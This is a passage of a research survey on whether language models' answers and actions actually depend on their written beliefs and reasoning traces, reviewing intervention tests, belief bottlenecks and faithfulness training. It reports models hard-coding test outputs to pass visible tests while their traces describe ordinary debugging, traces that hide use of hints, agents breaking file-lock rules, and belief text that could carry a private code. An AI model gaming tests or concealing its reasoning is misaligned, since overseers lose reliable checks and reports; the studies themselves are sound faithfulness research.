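It is still unknown whether the answers of the 2022 breakpoint models depend on their reported beliefs, as Richardson and colleagues concede in *Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs*. They measured how often the beliefs and the answers were correct, but a model could score well on both while computing them separately.

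The bAbI results suggest that the model's answers depend only loosely on its reported beliefs. On familiar stories, the model got 1.5% of its beliefs wrong but 5.1% of its answers. If every answer followed from two beliefs, wrong beliefs would make only about 3% of the answers wrong. This is weak evidence, because the beliefs needed to answer the questions may be harder to get right than average.

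### Two outputs from one encoder

Beliefs and answers can disagree because both come from the same vectors and neither comes from the other:

story → encoder → vectors → readout → beliefs

story → encoder → vectors → decoder → answer

The model does not compute its answer from the reported beliefs. If the apple is in the last place named in every training story, the decoder can simply answer with that place, while the readout tracks who has the apple and where that person is. Both will be right on every training story, so training does not push the decoder to use the information that the readout uses.

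The difference shows up only in a new kind of story. John gives Mary the apple in the kitchen, and then Daniel walks to the garden. The model correctly reports that Mary has the apple and is in the kitchen, but answers that the apple is in the garden.

A decoder may learn to use the information that belief training puts in the vectors, but the design doesn't require it to. The same is true of the model in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (2022), which has one decoder for descriptions of the situation and another for its ordinary output.

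Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built two models that predict which destination a simulated pedestrian will choose. Both learned from the same labels, which record the places each pedestrian thinks are open. One model predicts the destination directly from the encoded past routes, while the other predicts the pedestrian's beliefs and uses those instead. Only the second lets a tester mark a place as closed in the predicted beliefs and see whether the predicted destination changes.

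### Changing one belief

Negating a written step, as Barez and colleagues suggest, is one form of the intervention test. The tester can also substitute a different belief, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the answer matches the new belief. Suppose we add a fourth sentence to the apple story, "Mary went to the garden," and a model writes down its belief state before it answers "Where is the apple?" The tester can then edit the written belief state without changing the story.

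| Edit to the written beliefs | Answer the edited beliefs imply |
|---|---|
| None | garden |
| John has the apple, and Mary does not | kitchen |
| Mary is in the office, not the garden | office |
| John is in the hallway, not the kitchen | garden |

A model that answers "garden" in all four cases isn't using its written beliefs. The story never mentions an office, so a model that answers "office" after the third edit must have taken it from the beliefs. The last edit is a control. If it changes the answer, the model may be reacting to something looking odd rather than to what the beliefs say.

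The second edit has to change two propositions together. If the tester marks only "John has the apple" as true, two people have the apple and no answer is clearly right.

Overwriting "true" with "false" in a breakpoint model cannot change the answer, so the tester would have to change the vectors instead, as Li and colleagues did with T5. This test is less precise because a vector that encodes who has the apple probably encodes other things too.

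Changing the story doesn't test whether the answer depends on the reported beliefs either. If "Mary" becomes "Daniel" in the third sentence, a good model will change both its reported beliefs and its answer, even if it computes the two separately.

### What happens when someone edits the steps

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the intervention test on 12 language models. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate steps, so every edit to the steps has only one correct result. In one task, the model marks each item of a chemistry grading rubric as true or false and then gives the total score. Flipping an item worth two points should change the score by two.

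The results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, differ a lot by task. The table shows how often its answer matched its steps.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Checking a statement against a table | 66% | 77% | 56% |
| Checking a claim with sub-questions | 45% | 12% | 10% |
| Predicting a program's output | 74% | 17% | 16% |

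Somov and colleagues base their main conclusion on the difference between the first and last columns, which averages roughly 20 points across all models on three of the four tasks. But the last column can never be higher than the first, and ordinary errors are enough to make it lower. A model that adds up a rubric correctly 83% of the time will do so twice in a row about 69% of the time, which is almost exactly the chemistry result. So the gap is not evidence that the model ignores the edit.

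The drop from 74% to 17% on programs is much harder to explain by slips. The program and its input are still in the prompt, so a capable model can work out the output from them and ignore the edited step. Smaller models' answers matched the edited steps more often (47% of the time for Llama-3.1 70B), perhaps because these models are less able to work out the output without the steps.

It might seem reasonable for a model to ignore an edit that contradicts the text it was given, so Somov and colleagues told two models that someone might have changed the steps and that the steps take priority. This had no consistent effect. With the strongest wording, the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B matched its rubric both times rose from 52% to 63%, but on the claims it fell from 31% to 21%.

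Training the models to follow edited steps helped more on some tasks, but it also showed that agreement alone can be misleading. On the claims, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 92% and the agreement between its unedited steps and its answers from 72% to 93%, but the share of cases in which its answers matched both the unedited and the edited steps stayed at about 30%.

The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Case selection may explain part of this difference, since an edit can correct an error only where the model has already made one, and those cases are probably harder.

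### Right about the state, wrong about the answer

Models can also report a fact correctly but fail to use it. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) showed models pictures, described two changes in words, and asked for the final number of objects. In a separate request, they asked only for the starting number. Qwen3.5-9B gave the right starting number in 100 of 160 cases, but got the final number wrong in 50 of those 100. When Zhang and Lu put the correct starting number in the prompt, the model got all 50 right.

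The larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, did not consistently avoid this problem. It failed in only 11 of 96 such cases, but it did worse than the 9-billion-parameter model on a second test, about the relation between two objects. It reported the starting relation correctly in 41 of 47 cases but worked out the final relation in only 4, compared with 11 for the smaller model.

Zhang and Lu also trained Qwen3.5-9B on labels for both the states and the answers. On questions about changed scenes, the model classified both a true statement and its false counterpart correctly in 68.4% of cases, compared with 38.7% after training on answers alone. State labels can therefore improve answers considerably, but this doesn't show that the answers depend on the states the model would report, because better vectors would improve both the answers and the reported states.

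Agents show a similar mismatch. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b walk through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but chose it anyway. They also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. The favoured move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these changes all six of the model's reports about the current state stayed correct.

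In both studies, the question about the state was a separate request. The box experiments of Tang and colleagues suggest that a model may work out a fact only when someone asks for it. A correct report could therefore contain information that the model didn't have while it was choosing its answer.

### The file-lock experiments

The most detailed study of this problem is *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, October 2026), which tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Neither model had been trained on state labels for the task, so the study applies to breakpoint models only by analogy. It shows how ordinary models' actions can fail to match the states they report, but not whether joint training would make them match.

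The agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. It sees all the locks at the start, then gives one command per turn for up to eight turns. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a message says that the lock on a named file has changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent has to work this out from the prompt, which contains all the information it needs. For example, if beta.log starts unlocked and one message names it, it is now locked.

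Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the model reasons before each command and how much of its earlier text stays in the prompt. Past commands and messages stay in every condition. The table shows the share of attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule about locks.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning, deleted after each turn | 1.9% | 4.8% |
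| Reasoning, with only earlier replies kept | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Reasoning, with earlier replies and reasoning kept | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Most of the benefit comes from reasoning at the moment of decision. Keeping the old reasoning adds little here but helps in longer episodes. With sixteen turns and seven lock changes, it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. The reasoning agents were not simply avoiding file moves, since Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without.

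A note such as "beta.log is unlocked" is a written belief that can become false. In 75 cases, the agent's last note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then a message announced that the file's lock had changed. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B mistakenly moved the newly locked file in 31 of these cases when its notes stayed in the prompt, but in only 10 when they were removed. Fresh reasoning made both models respond much more to the change, but Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 21 cases.

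If the agent's only problem were keeping track of the locks, giving it a correct list of them should solve it. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this at 400 saved decision points per model by inserting an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
| A correct table of the state | 32% | 16% |
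| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The table lowered violations per attempt, but much less than reasoning did. Qwen3-8B tried far more moves when it had the table, so the number of violations rose from 21 to 32. The model often moved files that the table listed as locked.

This looks inconsistent with the picture experiments, where giving the 9-billion-parameter model the correct starting state fixed all of its failures. The results probably differ because simple arithmetic leads from a starting number to the final number, while an agent that knows a file is locked must also apply the rule against moving it. Most of Qwen3-8B's violations without reasoning did not come from failing to track changes. Of its 112 violations involving log files, 106 concerned files that the text had explicitly described as locked and that had stayed locked since. The model almost always answered correctly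 when asked about such files.

**Swapped reasoning.** To test whether the command depends on the content of the reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi made 114 pairs of histories for Qwen3-8B that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, the model moved the file in 45 of the unlocked versions and none of the locked ones. When they gave it the locked history with reasoning written for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 43 cases. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

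So the action depends strongly on the reasoning as a whole. Yet when they edited only the statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. The agent seems to follow the plan the reasoning arrives at, such as "move beta.log next", and that plan survives the edit. The simplest form of the intervention test may therefore show no effect even if the belief mattered when the model wrote the later steps, because those steps still contain its consequences. A fairer test would change the belief and have the model regenerate the reasoning that follows.

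The result also doesn't fully generalize. When the lock changed once during the episode, swapped reasoning still controlled Qwen3-8B's answers but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B's.

**Different parts of the prompt.** Mouseli and Moayedi compared which parts of the prompt the model uses to answer "Is beta.log currently locked?" and which it uses to choose a command without reasoning. They ran the model on a history in which the file was unlocked and replaced its hidden states at some positions with those from a version in which the file was locked. If this moves the output halfway to the output for the locked version, those positions account for about half the difference between the two outputs.

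For the question about the lock, the words of the question accounted for most of the difference in the middle layers. For the command, the earlier history accounted for up to 57% of the difference in Qwen3-8B and 39% in Qwen3.5-9B, well above its share for the question. The reply and the command might still start from the same record in an earlier layer. Even so, a correct reply about the lock is evidence of what the model can look up when asked, but only weak evidence of what it used to choose the command.

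Both models come from the same developer and are small by current standards, and the task has only four files. These effects could be much stronger or weaker in a larger model.

### After finding a wrong belief

A reader who finds a false belief will want to correct the answer, which is harder than finding the error. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (*What Am I Missing?*, May 2026) studied these two steps separately on mathematics problems. They use "belief state" to mean the range of final answers a model might reach from a given point, not a set of propositions.

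Their method pauses a model partway through a solution and has it write questions about its own work. For each question, a probe on the hidden states estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer. If any estimate is low, a second copy of the model answers the most promising question, and the first copy rewrites the current step given that answer.

The detection worked fairly well. The most selective version, which also used a separate model to grade the steps, intervened 539 times, and in about half of these cases the model would otherwise have got the answer wrong. When Luo and colleagues intervened on almost every problem in a set of competition mathematics, this was true of only about a fifth of the cases.

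The interventions themselves had almost no net effect on the number of right answers. They added about 21 in cases that were heading for a wrong answer but lost about 19 in cases that were heading for a right one. The worst losses were on problems the model had solved in all five of its unassisted attempts, where accuracy fell by 13.8 percentage points. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model treats a question as a sign that something is wrong and changes its answer even when it was right.

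Someone reading a belief state can see which belief is false, whereas the probe gives only a probability that the final answer will be wrong. The reader can therefore give the model the correct fact instead of a general warning that its answer may be wrong. That may be enough if the answer follows from the fact by a simple calculation, as in the picture experiments, but the file-lock agents often broke the rule even when they had the correct facts.

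A wrong belief also doesn't mean that the answer is wrong. If a model reports that John still has the apple but answers "garden", the answer may be correct and not have come from the reported belief. The reader should check the answer against the story before changing anything. If the answer is also wrong, the reader can correct the belief, have the model redo every later step, and compare the result with a second run in which the belief is left uncorrected. Without that second run, an improvement could be due to chance variation between attempts.

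With a two-output breakpoint model, neither a reader nor a developer can repair the model's answer by editing the beliefs it reports. The reader can still work out the answer by hand from the corrected beliefs, and the developer can add similar stories to the training data.

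## How can the answer be made to depend on the reported beliefs?

A developer can block every path from the text to the answer except the one through the reported beliefs, or leave the other paths open and train the model to use them less.

The first design is a *belief bottleneck*, in which the later computation receives information from the earlier text only through the reported belief state. A breakpoint model built this way would give its decoder a list of truth values and a question, but no vectors from the story. If someone edited the list so that Mary was in the office, the decoder could not recover her real location from the story. However, the decoder loses everything the list leaves out. If no proposition mentions the apple's colour, the decoder can't determine that the apple is red, even if the story states it.

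### Agents that act on written beliefs

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, built a belief bottleneck for agents. The belief state is a short text in the model's own words, not a list of truth values. At each step, the agent calls a language model twice:

1. The model receives the task instructions, its previous belief state, its last action and the result, and writes a new belief state.
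2. The model receives only the instructions and the new belief state, and chooses the next action.

In one game of Wordle, the agent has to guess the secret five-letter word GUARD. Its belief state already records that the word contains R but not C, O, N or Y. It guesses STARE and learns that A and R are in the right places and that the other three letters are not in the word. It adds these facts to its belief state. The model call that chooses the next guess receives this belief state, but not STARE or the feedback.

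Having a model write out its beliefs may do little to make its answer depend on them if the history stays in the prompt. When Lidayan and colleagues kept the history, DeepSeek R1 sometimes worked out the same facts again from the earlier guesses instead of using its belief state.

Deleting the history makes mistakes harder to correct. In Mastermind, a game about guessing a four-digit code, three possible codes remained after R1 guessed 4517: 4518, 4527 and 4537. R1 then relied on feedback from a guess it had never made and ruled out 4518, the correct code. With the full history, it could have checked whether it had made that guess. Agents also repeated questions after unhelpful replies such as "I'm not sure", because their beliefs had not changed. Across six tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did as well with beliefs as with the full history, but two DeepSeek models generally did worse.

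Lidayan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to write better beliefs. In *belief grading*, the model writes several versions of a belief state from the same input, and training favours the versions with higher grades. For a game about a three-character lock, a program works out from the full history which characters are still possible in each position. A belief state gets 1 if it matches the program's result exactly and 0 otherwise. Grading stops after the first wrong belief state in a game, so the model isn't penalised for errors carried over from an earlier belief state.

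No such program exists for their programming task, in which the agent questions a simulated user before writing code. The grade is the log probability the model gives to the user's latest reply, given the new belief state, the previous one and its own question. If the new belief state leaves out what the user said, the reply is harder to predict and the grade is lower.

A separate penalty keeps beliefs short:

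penalty = −k × max(0, length of the longest belief state − threshold)

With k at 0.01 and a threshold of 400 tokens, a belief state of 450 tokens receives a penalty of 0.5. The penalty does not discourage reasoning, because the agent's reasoning is not part of the belief state.

The table compares these agents with agents that used the same base model and kept the full history. The token counts measure the longest text the model handled at any step, which determines how much memory it needs.

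| Task | Full history | Beliefs only | Beliefs with grading or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock game, wrong guesses (lower is better) | 9.7 (2,050 tokens) | 10.8 (1,050) | 9.0 (800), grading |
| Programming, tests passed | 51.9% (1,408) | 45.5% (420) | 47.9% (601), grading |
| Answering 16 questions by search, number right | 3.63 (9,613) | 3.44 (1,039) | 3.45 (729), penalty |

The memory savings are large, from 57% to 92%. The gain in the lock game is less certain, because 0.7 guesses is not much more than the variation between runs, and a larger model did equally well with and without the full history. The reported lead on this type of game was about 20% in the first version of the paper and is 7% in the revised version. On the programming task, the bottleneck still lowers the score by four points after grading.

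An agent that relies on its beliefs will also rely on the false ones. In one search task, the agent had to compare the height of a building at 200 West Street with that of another building, but its belief state recorded a result for "110 West 7th Street". A reader can spot this error by comparing the belief with the question, but the next model call has no search results to correct it with.

### Answering without the question

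*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to ordinary questions. The model reads a question and writes a trace of at most 50 to 150 tokens, depending on the task. The same model then has to predict the answer from the trace, without seeing the question. "Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the trace.

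The reward compares the model with a frozen copy from before training:

reward = ln p(right answer | new trace) − ln p₀(right answer | old trace)

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to the right answer given the new trace, and p₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it given the old trace, which the frozen copy also writes. If p is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.2, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39, and nobody has to label the steps to compute it.

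Before the training, Llama 3.1 8B listed the fifteen numbers it was asked to add and gave a wrong total. Afterward, it kept a running sum, with steps such as 6 + 89 = 95 and 95 + 38 = 133. The table compares the trained model with one that had the same training but still had access to the question when answering.

| Task | Before training | Question visible | Trace only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
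| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

The average loss is 3.6 points, but on MMLU it is 13, possibly because MMLU questions come with four written options and the trace must include any information the model needs from them.

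Viteri and colleagues also damaged the traces, for example by deleting tokens or replacing characters. On ARC-Challenge, this lowered the trace-only model's accuracy by 25 points more than the other model's. Part of that difference follows from the setup, because a model that can't see the question has no other information to use when its trace is unreadable. The test shows that the model depends on the trace but doesn't identify which steps matter.

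The trace could also contain the answer. A model might work out the answer while reading the question, write some plausible steps, and put the answer at the end, so the second call would only have to copy it. Viteri and colleagues consider this unlikely for problems too hard to solve while reading, but they claim only that the trace is sufficient for the answer, not that it is fully faithful.

### Extra information in plain words

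The later computation in a bottleneck may also extract more information from the reported beliefs than a human reader would. Researchers call this *leakage* and have studied it in concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named and then use those predictions to choose a final label.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives the example of a model that has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only two concepts, whether it is a 3 and whether it is a 4. Both concepts are false for a 7 and for an 8, so their truth values can't distinguish the two digits. If all ten digits are equally common, a classifier that uses only the truth values can be right at most 60% of the time.

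But the first part of the model passes on probabilities, not truth values. Suppose it usually gives a 7 a 3% chance of being a 3, and an 8 a 6% chance. A reader would take both numbers to mean "not a 3", but the second part can learn that 3% means odd and 6% means even. This leak happens even when the first part learns only the concepts and the second part is trained afterwards. It also undermines the intervention test, because editing a truth value may leave the leaked information in place or destroy it by accident.

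*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" bottlenecks, which round each probability to 0 or 1 and so remove most of this information. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage is weaker with rounded values but still occurs. For example, if both parts train together, the first can learn to mark a false concept as true whenever that helps the second choose the right label.

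Written beliefs leave more room for leakage because the writer also chooses their wording and order. Ten true propositions can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so the order alone could identify one of that many answers. An agent might mention Mary first whenever the answer is "kitchen" and John first whenever it is "office", and a reader would not notice because every sentence would still be true.

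The leakage studies cited here tested classifiers with named concepts, so they don't show how often leakage happens in text. Viteri and colleagues try to prevent it by penalizing traces that the original model would have been unlikely to write. They also found that as training improved Llama's traces, they became more useful to other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, which is unlikely to be able to interpret a private code. However, a trace that simply states the answer would also be useful to other models.

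The grading method in the programming task gives less protection because it rewards a belief state from which the same model can reconstruct the user's reply. A code that only this model can decode could therefore earn a high grade. Lidayan and colleagues looked at belief states and found them easy to understand, but such text can still contain a code.

The usual way to detect leakage is to compare a predicted concept with its true value. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form, task leakage, by the condition

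I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A prediction should not say more about the label than the truth does. A second form concerns pairs of concepts: two predictions carry more information about each other than their true values do.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculates both scores for four types of concept model. On the first, which measures leakage, the basic concept bottleneck scores 0.052 and a version with probabilistic concepts scores 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, comes from a model that predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concepts leak almost nothing because the label doesn't depend on them, so a low leakage score is a good sign only if an intervention test also shows that the label depends on the concepts.

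A tester could have another program reword and reorder a written belief state without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, the model was using something other than the meaning. A developer could also build this rewriting into the system. In the lock game, a second model already converts each belief state into three lists of possible characters for grading. If the agent chose its next guess from those lists, the wording and order of the original sentences could not affect the guess.

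### Weakening the direct route during training

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, let the model see the question when it answers, but change training so that the model learns less from that direct route. They describe two paths to an answer:

prompt → trace → answer

prompt → answer

Their main measure compares how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text. For every token, they calculate how strongly a tiny change in its vector would affect the loss on the answer, then add up these sensitivities within each part. If the prompt contributes 30, the trace 60 and the answer's own earlier tokens 10, the prompt's share, called the direct share, is 0.3 and the trace's share is 0.6. A more faithful model should have a lower direct share and a higher trace share.

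To check the measure, they gave two models questions with misleading hints and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Both shares ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as expected. But with only two models, a meaningless measure would also produce the right order half the time. Another measure, which blocks access to the trace and checks how much the answer changes, ranked the two models in the wrong order.

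Jia and colleagues tested four changes to reinforcement learning that affect only how the model learns from its attempts and rewards.

- The *update mask* prevents the answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the program calculates the update.
- The *gradient mask* lets them attend to it, but blocks the learning signal along that path.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to changes in the parameters.
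- *FACT* disturbs the hidden states of the prompt, which makes the prompt a less reliable source.

In the first task, a small Gemma model solves arithmetic problems that include a "Stanford professor's" guess, which is right 75% of the time. With standard training, the model learned to copy the guess, usually without mentioning it. All four changes made the guess appear in the trace much more often, and CoT Gradient also improved accuracy when the guess was wrong. However, any trace containing the guessed number counts as a mention. This measure is crude because, when the guess is right, a trace that works out the answer without using the guess will usually contain that number too.

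In a second, more informative test, Jia and colleagues altered the guess in either the prompt or the trace and compared how much the answer probabilities shifted. Standard training made the prompt increasingly dominant. With three of the changes, the trace had about as much influence as the prompt, or more. The prompt still affected the answer directly in these cases, but less than under standard training.

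In the second task, models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair code and were rewarded for passing visible tests. They learned to write the expected outputs into the program as a lookup table. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but the smaller model passed only about 32% of the hidden ones. After standard training, the traces described ordinary debugging and almost never mentioned the lookup table. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made it appear in the trace much more often, while the gradient mask did not help, and the models still cheated under all four methods.

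For mathematics, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems without hints and added wrong hints only in the test. CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy on ordinary problems, and the model followed wrong hints about as often as one with standard training. But the model trained with CoT Gradient kept acknowledging the hints in its trace, while the one with standard training did so less and less as training went on. The two attention masks needed too many computing resources to test here, because their requirements grow with the square of the text's length.

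### Training on altered steps

Changing one sentence in a finished trace can miss its influence, as in the file-lock experiments. *LIFT*, by Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem by having the model rewrite everything after the change. The program replaces one step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, such as another sum in a mathematics problem, and the model continues from there. The score for step i is

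sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

where q is the question, a the model's original answer, r the original trace and r⁽ⁱ⁾ the trace with step i replaced and the later steps rewritten. If the probability of the original answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A step that makes no difference scores 0.

Training uses the altered traces with scores between 0.5 and 8. Lower scores usually mean that the model ignored or corrected the change, and higher scores usually mean that the text became incoherent. The model learns only from the text after the altered step, so it doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts.

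In one example, the question is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a type of dance music, at a funeral. Qwen3-4B answered "true" both before and after training. Before training, it wrote four sensible steps, each with a score of 0. After training, it wrote three steps with scores of about 3, which means changing any of them made the original answer about 20 times less likely.

The scores were higher for all three models on all three test sets than for the same models trained only on final answers. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but their results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K show a drop from 50% to 41%, with error ranges that don't overlap. On the same problems, one of the two Qwen models lost 3 points and the other lost none.

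To protect accuracy, the program adds the correct answer to the end of many altered traces. This may work against the method's purpose, because it teaches the model to answer correctly after its reasoning has gone wrong. It may also be why the scores fall as the weight on correct answers rises. When that weight went from zero to full, Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K fell from 2.29 to 1.71, while the share of problems it got right rose from 24% to 41%.

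A high score also isn't always desirable. A careful reader who finds an irrelevant sum in the middle of a solution will ignore it, but this measure counts that as unfaithful. LIFT could therefore make a model more likely to follow steps it should ignore, as well as more reliant on its own steps.

### Tying a vector to a variable

Interchange intervention training also specifies what the answer should become after each change. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts with a simple program that solves the task and links each of the program's variables to a chosen part of the network. To locate the apple, the program could find who has it and then look up where that person is.

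Take one story in which Mary has the apple in the kitchen while John is in the garden, and another in which John has the apple. The trainer runs the network on both and copies the vector for "who has the apple" from the second into the first. The program makes the same swap and gets "garden", because John now has the apple and the first story places him there. The loss is

loss = difference between the network's answer after the swap and the program's answer after the swap

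A network that ignores the vector will still answer "kitchen", so the loss will be high. If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program correctly predicts the effect of every such swap, but there are too many pairs to try them all.

Geiger and colleagues compared this with training on labels alone, which is close to breakpoint training. Each input was a square of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The label-trained network had extra classifiers that predicted the four digits from its vectors, and training on their errors updated the network too. The test images had digits in positions where they never appeared in training.

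| Training | Right answers, test images | Swaps with the right result, training images | Swaps with the right result, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Answers and digit labels | 0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Interchange training | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training and digit labels | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

The results on test images exaggerate the advantage of interchange training, because it also moved vectors between positions, which gave the network practice with the missing combinations. Without those moves, the network got only 0.1% of the test images right. On training images, where the comparison is fairer, labels raised the share of correct swaps by only about half a percentage point, while interchange training raised it by ten.

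Labels helped more in a task about following written commands on a grid. With new combinations of colours, they raised the share of correct swaps from 44% to 68%, almost as much as interchange training, which raised it to 71%. With new combinations of sizes, labels raised the share from 36% to 46%, while interchange training raised it to 65%. Belief labels alone may therefore make the answer depend somewhat on the reported beliefs, but a developer would have to test for this in each case.

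The trainer must also choose which part of the network to link to each variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that different choices can give different results. In a breakpoint model, the readout would have to use the same vectors that the trainer swaps, or the reported belief could still differ from the one that affects the answer.

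### What each method requires

| Method | What it forces | Labels needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBEL | Earlier events can affect an action only through the written beliefs | Task rewards; correct beliefs for one form of grading | Two model calls per step; lost details and uncorrected errors |
| Markovian training | The answer comes from the trace alone | Final answers | 3.6 points of accuracy on average, 13 on MMLU |
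| Information-flow training | Nothing once training ends; it favours the route through the trace | Task rewards | Attention masks too expensive for long texts; cheating continues |
| LIFT | Nothing once training ends; it favours answers that change with the steps | Final answers and a collection of facts | About 24 hours to prepare data from 1,000 questions for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
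| Interchange intervention training | At zero loss, chosen vectors affect the answer as the program specifies | A program that gives the answer after any swap | Writing the program and choosing the vectors |

For bAbI, interchange training would need no new annotation, because a short program could use the simulator's records to compute the answer after any swap. For law or medicine, nobody has a program that can compute how the answer should change when one belief changes. Developers in those fields could still use a bottleneck, since it needs only final answers or task rewards, but they would have to check it for leakage.

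## Can a model learn to write correct-looking steps without reasoning by them?

Yes. Small models that learned to write search steps for the wrong maze solved new mazes about as often as models that learned the right steps, and far more often than models that wrote no steps. So better answers after training on intermediate steps don't show whether a model reasons by those steps. The models trained on correct steps did usually write steps that fit their answers.

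*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes these experiments from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in 2026. The figures below come from that version unless the text mentions an earlier one.

### A search that a program can check

Each maze is a 30 by 30 grid of cells, each either free or a wall. The model receives a description of the maze with a start and a goal, and has to write a path between them. A correct path doesn't have to be the shortest, but every move must lead to a free neighbouring cell and the last move must reach the goal.

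The training steps come from A*, a standard search algorithm from 1968. A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell n on the list, it adds two numbers:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and h(n) estimates the moves still needed by counting the rows and columns between the cell and the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total and puts its free neighbours on the list. When it reaches the goal, it follows the cells back to the start to recover the path.

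The program writes a "create" step whenever it puts a cell on the list and a "close" step whenever it explores one. Suppose the start is (1, 1), the goal is (3, 1), and the only free cells next to the start are (2, 1) and (1, 2). After the start cell, the record continues like this:

| Step | Meaning |
|---|---|
| create 2 1 c1 c1 | (2, 1) is one move from the start and about one from the goal, total 2 |
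| create 1 2 c1 c3 | (1, 2) is one move from the start and about three from the goal, total 4 |
| close 2 1 c1 c1 | A* explores (2, 1) because its total is lower |
| create 3 1 c2 c0 | (3, 1), the goal, is two moves from the start |
| close 3 1 c2 c0 | A* reaches the goal and stops |

A checking program then tests a model's trace by carrying out its steps in order. It rejects the whole trace if any step is garbled, enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, or closes a cell that is already closed or was never on the list. It also rejects the trace if the search never reaches the goal or if the model's final path differs from the one its steps imply. None of these rules requires the model to explore the cell with the lowest total, so a valid trace is a coherent search but not necessarily the one A* would have done.

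Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models from random weights, using the architecture of a small Qwen model reduced to about 380 million parameters. The models had a vocabulary of 944 tokens for mazes and search steps and were never trained on ordinary language.

### Steps for the wrong maze

The researchers trained some models on paths alone and others on a search record followed by the path. For a third group, they shuffled the search records among the mazes, so one training text might contain the description of maze 1, the search record for maze 4, and the correct path for maze 1. The record still looks like a search, but it is unrelated to the maze it accompanies.

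All three groups trained on mazes without loops. The table shows how many paths they got right on new mazes of that type and on cave-like mazes with open chambers and loops. The main results in the published version come from training on 500,000 mazes, while an earlier version used 50,000.

| Text before the path | Familiar, 500,000 | Cave-like, 500,000 | Familiar, 50,000 | Cave-like, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
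| None | 10.0% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct record | 79.9% | 0.0% | 50.1% | 2.5% |
| Swapped record | 83.3% | 11.7% | 51.6% | 26.0% |
| Swapped record, second shuffle | not given | not given | 41.5% | 31.3% |

The small leads of models with swapped records on familiar mazes mean little, because a different shuffle of the same records lowered accuracy by ten points. The gap between models with any record and models without one is far too large for the choice of shuffle to explain. The advantage of swapped records on cave-like mazes appeared with both shuffles, though the models still failed on most of those mazes.

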